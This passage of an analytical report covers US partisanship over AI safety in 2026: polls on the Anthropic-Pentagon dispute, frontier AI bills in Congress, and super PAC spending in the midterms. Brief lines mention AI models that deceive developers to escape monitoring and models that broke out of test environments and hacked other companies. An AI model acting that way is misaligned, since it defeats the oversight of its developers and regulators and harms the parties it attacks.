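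| Data for Progress, March | Government may compel AI access for military operations | 27% | 55% | 28 points |
| Change Research, March | Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

Anthropic's general reputation differed little by party. In May, Republicans and Democrats scored the company only 1 point apart in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the country's most visible brands, Axios reported. The poll hadn't included Anthropic before. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. A Republican could evidently side with Hegseth in the dispute without thinking badly of Anthropic in general, or without having heard much about the dispute.

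### How sponsors and wording affect the results

Groups that campaign on AI or surveillance paid for several of these polls, and some described the results more favorably than the numbers justify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8. The nonprofit's president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), which announced the results, put support for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons at three-quarters of Americans in its headline. *National Tracking Poll* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which gives the full results, shows that 76% were concerned about government surveillance but only 57% supported limits on it.

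Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) is similarly selective. It gives the Republican figure for the question on personal data, where most Republicans agreed with Demand Progress, but omits it for the question on military access, where most did not. The same poll told respondents that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows some surveillance without a warrant, but not that Section 702 targets foreigners abroad. That omission probably made the law less popular, and only 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans wanted to renew it unchanged.

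The sponsor's influence can also be harder to see, because small changes in wording affect people's answers even when nobody is trying to mislead. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. When asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, 57% objected and 29% accepted it. Few people will reject "meaningful human judgment", a phrase as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

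Answers about surveillance differ even more. In the same survey, 24% would let the government use AI to "continuously track and analyze" Americans' communications and movements. Later that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 45% in favor of the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" and 44% against. Quinnipiac's question includes a reason for surveillance and doesn't specify that Americans would be the targets.

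Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if an AI company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Of the respondents, 41% would negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the United States, and 31% weren't sure. The poll didn't offer the option of having the Pentagon drop the contract and buy from another company, which might have drawn people from all the other answers.

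*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. These questions are good tests of standards against two extremes, but they don't show whether people would prefer strict standards to weak ones, which is closer to the choice Congress usually faces.

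A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. Voters agree most widely on human control of lethal force, and that agreement appears in polls for several sponsors, including the one for Fox News, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together. Results that appear only under one group's wording are the ones to doubt.

### Safety against the race with China

Trump has argued against slowing AI development because China could gain an advantage. Most voters prefer safety when pollsters ask about this trade-off, but Republicans are less likely to. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to keep the United States ahead in technology, so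 the sponsor's interests don't obviously explain the result.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority chose stricter AI rules even when told the rules might give China the lead, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. By contrast, a September Politico poll found Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead, even though 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

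Mentioning China can change some people's answers. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The share who did rose by 14 points after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, but at 33% they were still a minority.

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ over what else they value, rather than over human control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay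 and Sanders, 2026). A campaigner who asks only about human control will find agreement, but much less of it among Republicans if an opponent presents the same rule as helping China.

### Has the gap grown since 2023?

Pollsters can show whether the parties are moving apart on AI only by repeating a question with the same wording and publishing the answers by party, and few have done so.

The best polling series measures worry about AI, not support for regulating it. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to say they were, but by June 2025 the shares were almost identical, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*.

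Answers to other questions suggest that Democrats have since become clearly more worried than Republicans. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fox News asked voters the same question in 2023 and March 2026, and the share concerned about AI rose from 56% to 66%, with Democrats among the groups with the biggest increases. In the May Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

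This change happened as Trump, who strongly promotes AI, took office, so political cues are a plausible cause. His enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans, as Axios suggests. Democrats may have grown more afraid of AI because his administration and the companies close to it were directing its use. The polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

It is less clear that the parties have moved apart on regulation itself. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that 75% of each party favored a "careful controlled approach" to AI in a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll. The gap between the parties was 9 points on the 2025 Gallup question and 6 points on the February 2026 question about the federal agency. These numbers don't form a trend because the questions covered different topics. Change Research found that a majority of Republicans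 supported stricter rules in March 2025, but in April 2026 it reported only that more Republicans supported them than opposed them. Republican support may have fallen, or the results may differ because the second question mentioned losing the lead to China while the first mentioned only companies' competitiveness.

Even after more than a year of Trump's deregulation, few of his voters wanted no rules on AI. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, 13% of them said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20 and found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. There is therefore fairly good evidence of a growing party gap in how much people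 worry about AI, but weak evidence of one in whether they want rules.

### Is the American pattern unusual?

Most Americans prefer safety, and that preference is common in other countries too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

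Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to prefer a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. That effect was about four times as large as the effect of who wrote the rules or whether they were international. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and it was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Americans also preferred government rules to companies' own rules. Unlike respondents in five of the countries, they had no clear preference for international regulation over national regulation.

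Left-right ideology did not shape which proposals people preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favor government rules more strongly. How risky, unpredictable and personally important people thought AI was mattered more. This fits the American polls in which both parties support the same safety rule.

But the study is weaker evidence on whether Americans' party gaps are unusual. Its analysis of ideology combined all seven countries and measured views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility rather than party loyalty. Someone with moderate views on those subjects can still be a committed Republican. The proposals also lacked politicians' names and party endorsements, the cues that divided Americans over Anthropic and Hegseth. A better comparison would need a similar dispute between a government and an AI company in another country.

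### Why agreement among voters creates little pressure

Suppose 80% of a district's voters want a human to approve every lethal strike, but only one voter in 100 would switch from their representative to the opponent over it. A representative who would otherwise win by 10 points would still win by 8.

Voters worry about AI, but they worry more about other problems. In the March Fox News poll, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation and 81% about healthcare. In July, 84% of likely voters chose threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). Pew found the same month that voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy. Attention to the government's own use of AI was low even at the height of the Anthropic dispute. On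 March 9 and 10, only 15% of registered voters told RMG Research that they were following news about it very closely, according to Napolitan News Service (2026).

Neither party has won over most adults on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy in Pew's July survey of 3,554 adults.

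Polls that push people to pick a party give less consistent results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led 42% to 40% in a September New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In April, Fox News (2026) had found Democrats ahead 51% to 46%, within the margin of error, with 84% of Republicans picking their own party. When AP-NORC let people choose "neither", only about half of each party's supporters picked their own party. Much of the apparent party loyalty on AI may therefore come from polls that don't offer another option.

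This leaves politicians of both parties with some freedom. Republican leaders can oppose popular limits with little political risk, and Democrats may not win many votes by sponsoring strong bills. Neither group has to settle what "human control" means. In each party, 81% want a human to make the final decision before any lethal force. Taken literally, that would go further than Slotkin's bill, which doesn't require approval of each shot. But nobody knows how many of them would still insist on human approval if the Pentagon said more Americans would die as a result.

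Voters may also struggle to know whom to blame. When AI rules move through Congress without a separate recorded vote, even voters who care may be unable to find out where their representative stands. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters faulted both Trump's administration and Congress for not taking AI's risks seriously enough (summarized in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

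## Is AI safety regulation becoming a party-line issue?

Since 2023, the parties' leaders in Washington have moved apart on rules for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and most members of Congress have moved with them. These rules mostly concern testing, incident reporting and release. But neither party is united. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws, and in late 2026 a Republican helped write the strongest safety bill short of a ban.

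### Joint forums, then a repealed order

In the fall of 2023, two Democratic and two Republican senators hosted nine closed forums where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and critics of the industry. In their 2024 roadmap, the four hosts called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI but left nearly all the rules to committees. House leaders set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024, and all 24 endorsed its recommendations. Don Beyer, a Democrat on the task force, recalled "a real bipartisan push to do something" in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. This agreement was easy to keep because nobody had to vote on a binding rule for companies.

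President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act, the law the Pentagon later threatened to use against Anthropic. The Commerce Department also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. His administration presented Biden's policies as barriers to innovation, according to *Regulating AI* (2026).

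In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The new name dropped the word "safety", but the office kept testing models for national security risks.

The two administrations differed less over how the government itself should use AI. Biden's budget office issued rules for agencies in March 2024, and Trump's replaced them in April 2025. Both sets of rules require agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly list of their AI uses and add safeguards when AI affects people's rights or safety. For example, a veterans' hospital that wants software to rank patients by risk has to test it first, assess its likely effects, monitor it and make sure a person can oversee it. Both versions allow waivers and exempt national security systems. Trump's version dropped several provisions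 on discrimination.

As with Colorado's limits on police facial recognition, Republicans may find these rules easier to accept because they restrain the government rather than private companies.

### The 99–1 vote and the retreat from preemption

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to comply with the Senate's budget rules, Transformer reported. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, abandoned it, and then offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment on July 1, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

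When senators voted on the moratorium on state AI rules alone, the parties were only about 2 percentage points apart. But the result overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to delete it once it was bound to lose. NOTUS suggests the proposal had attracted so much criticism that Senate Republicans had almost no choice but to delete it. Senators were also rejecting a moratorium that would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones.

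Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025 but failed to attach it to the defense bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed a legislative plan, but Republicans disagreed over children's safety, copyright and data centers, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

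By then, states had AI laws that Congress could override. After a dispute over an earlier California bill that relied more on liability, legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned to transparency bills. These would require major developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing risks and for keeping models secure (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California and New York enacted theirs in 2025.

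In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft that would impose federal rules on frontier developers in exchange for preempting state regulation of them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argues that it would be harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

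According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws applied some duties to smaller ones. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. But the definition was broader in that it didn't require anyone to have been harmed.

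On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Trahan later released a revised version that doesn't override stronger state laws, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

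| Proposal | State laws it would block | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Senate deleted it 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulation of AI developers, for three years | Obernolte and Trahan replaced it with a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | Trahan revised it |
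| FRONTIER Act, revised | None that are stronger | Obernolte no longer a formal sponsor |

Obernolte, the leading Republican behind the compromise, left as its preemption of state law shrank. He may have left because Democrats were no longer offering as much preemption as Republicans wanted in return for federal rules. House Republicans had similarly wanted a single national standard on consumer privacy. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking, so he may come back.

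### Republicans: Washington's leaders against the populists and the states

Trump has called warnings that AI could cause human extinction a "hoax". In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company were calling for slower development. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but wanted a summit with company leaders first.

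Sacks's reply is a fair test of whether the companies mean what they say, but it doesn't address competition. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't, so its leaders could sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down first.

Other Republicans have broken with the White House. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk", and in 2025 he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. Hawley also objects on cultural grounds, saying in a speech quoted in *What Washington Says About AGI* that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the 2025 moratorium and later signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mike Rogers,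 the party's Senate candidate in Michigan (not the House committee chairman of the same name), said the warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

State Republicans have been more willing to regulate AI than federal Republicans. Utah, like Democratic-led Connecticut and Washington, now requires developers to embed data in digital content that shows whether AI created or altered it, according to Fortune (2026). Some other Republican-led states have held back. In 2026, legislators from both parties introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. Republican bills more often included strong age checks and parental oversight (Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026)). David Primo, a political scientist quoted in WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans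 in states*, says big technology companies have "scrambled" the usual alignments of left and right.

Sponsorship in the states is much more one-sided. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 AI measures in the 2025 sessions. Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84, although Republicans held more than half of all state legislative seats. Only three were bipartisan. The count covers every kind of AI bill and does not record votes, so it shows which party is more eager to regulate, but not how strongly the other party objects.

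Trump's policy has also changed. Bullock traces the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

On September 29, the administration announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence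 Force"*), which has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Trump still opposes strict regulation, but Republicans can now support outside audits without disagreeing with him.

### Democrats: a ban, a regulator or a committee

In September, Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan investigative committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to allow federal safety reviews of its models.

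LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that House Democrats who wanted an AI committee might struggle to win over colleagues on committees that already oversaw AI.

Other Democrats are wary of hindering the industry. Senator Mark Warner opposed an earlier proposal from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction of new data centers. Colorado's legislature weakened its 2024 law against AI discrimination under pressure from the Democratic governor, Jared Polis. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first frontier safety bill in 2024 before signing the transparency law the next year.

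Campaign money could explain some of this caution, as Darrell West of Brookings suggested to NOTUS. The main industry-funded network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $9.3 million supporting Republicans by July 2026, according to Citation Needed. It had also spent $8 million attacking Democrats and nothing attacking Republicans. But some Democrats are cautious because they worry about losing to China, or because they want to protect consumers without holding back technology companies.

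### Two counts of Congress that disagree

In June 2026, NOTUS classified about 255 members of Congress by their views on AI, based on their bills and public statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Less than 15% of each party took the opposite view. NOTUS concluded that views in Congress now largely follow party lines.

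Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects, using their votes and statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

The counts differ partly because they measured different things. NOTUS placed members on one scale from critical to positive, so a Democrat who opposed a data center and a Democrat who wanted safety tests could both count as critical. NOTUS also emailed every office and, after hearing from staff, moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". The only Republican office that objected wanted its member listed as more positive. Newsweek separated the subjects, but averages can hide members at the extremes.

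*What Washington Says About AGI* looked at these extremes by using one AI model to collect members' statements and another to score their concern about risks to humanity. Most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats, but there was little pattern among the rest, and the search found no substantial statements from 151 members. Newsweek's figures are the better guide to views on safety rules because they separate the subject from data centers. They suggest that party is a poor predictor of a member's view of safety.

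### Four bills at the end of 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a narrower plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By December, the most prominent proposals were mainly Democratic.

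| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations assess models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards |
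| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

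Suppose a company builds a model that can do most of the company's own research. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organization would assess the model, but the model wouldn't have to meet a federal standard. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model even before the company used it internally, and CAISI could limit how quickly the company's AI capabilities grew and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Sanders and Casar's ban would probably stop work on such a model long before it was finished.

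The SAFE AI Act would therefore give far-reaching powers to the office that had "safety" in its name until Trump's administration removed the word. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, though most of its rules would take 18 months to start. It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back strict safety rules, but one member out of more than 200 House Republicans is almost no evidence of where the party stands.

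Maloy's reasons may matter more than the count. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, and that the bill "leaves room for Utah" to set its own safeguards. Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself, and pointed to AI models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Both supported state authority, which almost the whole Senate had united behind in 2025.

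### The midterms as a test of backing both parties

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through both parties in the 2026 elections. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the Democratic arm of Public First's network,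 told CNBC that people "from pro-Trump to anti-Trump" recognized the need for government involvement.

According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of that, and Public First and other groups critical of the industry spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker with a total of $79 million.

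The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported rules for the industry.

In the general election, results followed party more than position on AI. The table leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats.

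| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |

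Public First, the AI safety network, backed four Democrats, who all won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. Candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry network, showed the same party pattern, so Public First's results are weak evidence that voters reward support for AI safety only in Democrats. In one Florida district, the networks reversed their expected roles, and Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, defeated Republican Scott Singer, backed by the safety network.

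Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Gage and Friedman, 2026). In a wave that large, a network's record mostly depends on how many Republicans it backed in competitive races. If Public First's advertisements cut a Republican's losing margin from six points to four, the race would still count as a failure, while a Democrat who would have won anyway would count as a success. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed, won in heavily Democratic San Francisco, so his victory is very little evidence of the network's influence.

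Comparing the margins of Republicans whom Public First supported with those of similar Republicans it didn't support would be a better test than the tallies of wins and losses. It also isn't known whether support from a network funded by Anthropic, a company Trump had denounced, hurt any Republican.

The same problem affects the results of the groups that attacked candidates close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together is led in part by someone who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Together they listed 11 general-election targets, but both lists included Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they opposed ten candidates. All ten lost, and nine were Republicans. The defeat of the tenth, Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because a Democratic wave can't explain it.

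Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were AI boosters. NOTUS's count suggests that about 70% of all House Republicans were boosters. At that rate, 15 members picked at random would include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight. The Newsweek and NOTUS scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the figure is weak evidence that members lost their seats because of their position on AI.

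Ballot measures on data centers were less exposed to the Democratic wave because voters were choosing a policy rather than a candidate. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. A more Democratic electorate than usual could have changed a few results but hardly 40, which means many Republicans must have voted against data centers too. But opponents probably pushed for votes where the projects were already unpopular, so the measures exaggerate how widespread opposition is.

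Disputes over data centers concern electricity bills, water and land rather than dangerous models. Someone can vote against a data center without having an opinion about testing frontier AI. In the exit poll, 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question didn't separate the two.

Data centers seem to be the subject on which voters in both parties agree most and their representatives in Congress differ most. Democrats campaigned on this difference. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, nearly twice what all the AI-focused super PACs spent. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. The campaign was hardly about safety rules, but they could also become a Democratic issue if voters come to see Democrats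 as the party that stands up to the AI industry.

### Which signs of party division are present?

Some signs of a party divide are clear, and others are missing because Congress has voted so little.

| Sign | Evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders take opposite sides | Trump and Johnson resist new laws, while Democratic leaders call for urgent action | Yes |
| Sponsors come mostly from one party | Three Republicans on the July FRONTIER Act, one on the major bills in December | Increasingly |
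| Recorded votes split by party | 99–1 against the moratorium, and no floor vote on a major frontier bill | No |
| The parties disagreed before leaders took sides | Local officials differed over regulation in 2022 and 2023 | Yes, but less by 2023 |
| The parties agree on mild rules and divide over strict ones | The strictest of the three regulatory bills is the only one with a Republican sponsor | Not clearly |
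| Allied groups line up with one party | Both main super PAC networks backed both parties, but newer groups favor Democrats | Partly |
| Voters sort by party | Polls show a growing gap in worry about AI, but not clearly in support for rules | Not yet |

Local officials were already divided by party over AI regulation before Trump returned to office, which is a reason not to blame him for the whole divide. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republicans consistently supported government regulation less than Democrats did, though the parties' views of AI's effects were more similar. Still, by 2023 most of the Republican officials supported regulation, and there were some signs that the gap was shrinking. The results fit an older disagreement about government regulation better than one about whether AI is dangerous.

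Trump probably widened the gap in Congress. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". But three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, after Trump had opposed strict regulation for 18 months. His opposition alone therefore can't explain why only one was sponsoring a major bill in December. Republicans also had less reason to sponsor bills by then, because the later ones left out preemption and the party had just lost its majority.

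Sponsorship will become harder to interpret in January, when Republicans move into the minority. A few more Republican sponsors on a safety bill in 2027 could reflect that move more than a change of mind about AI.

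## Can a safety position presented as non-political keep support in both parties?

A safety position presented as non-political can keep support in both parties as long as neither party's leaders have much reason to attack it. Once either party's leaders do, good arguments and careful wording offer limited protection. Climate change and COVID-19 became partisan issues in the United States even though campaigners and officials presented them as matters of science and safety. Researchers have since tested several ways to win support across party lines and found mostly small effects.

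### Reasons, wording and effect

Calling a position "non-political" can mean three things. Its reasons can be non-partisan, so that its supporters would hold it whichever party governed. Its wording can be non-partisan, so that a reader couldn't guess the author's party from the text. Or it can have no partisan effect, so that it neither burdens one party's leaders more than the other's nor pushes the parties' supporters apart. Campaigners can choose their reasons and wording, but the effect depends on how other people react.

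Anthropic's two limits on military use illustrate the difference. The company refused to supply fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable, which would be equally true under a Democratic president. Its public wording was also neutral. In The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules*, Tom Malinowski, a former Democratic congressman, points out that both limits were in the usage policy the Pentagon accepted when it signed its contract with the company. The same wording caused no public fight between the parties for about six months.

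Anthropic's limits became partisan when a Republican defense secretary demanded that the company remove them. Anthropic then had to either keep the limits and defy a Republican administration or drop them and give it what it wanted. Describing the choice differently could not have made it neutral.

The rule treats the parties equally, since it would bind a Democratic defense secretary just as tightly. But only one party runs the Pentagon at a time, and the rule restricts only that party. Suppose a Democratic administration wanted AI to search purchased location data for members of right-wing militias, and Anthropic refused. Many Democrats would probably accuse the company of obstructing an elected government, and some Republicans would praise it. House votes on surveillance warrants shifted in much this way between 2018 and 2024. A limit can therefore be even-handed over several decades and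 still anger the party in power each time it is applied.

It is also hard for a company to prove that its reasons aren't partisan. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done under a President Harris, so its critics in the administration could cite its executives' politics and its hiring of former Biden officials as evidence of partisanship. A company with no such history would be harder to call partisan, but it would still be obstructing the government.

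### Climate change and the other party's messengers

Campaigners presented climate change as a threat to everyone, with scientific evidence behind it. Even so, Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s, as Merkley and Stecula note in *Party Cues in the News* (2020).

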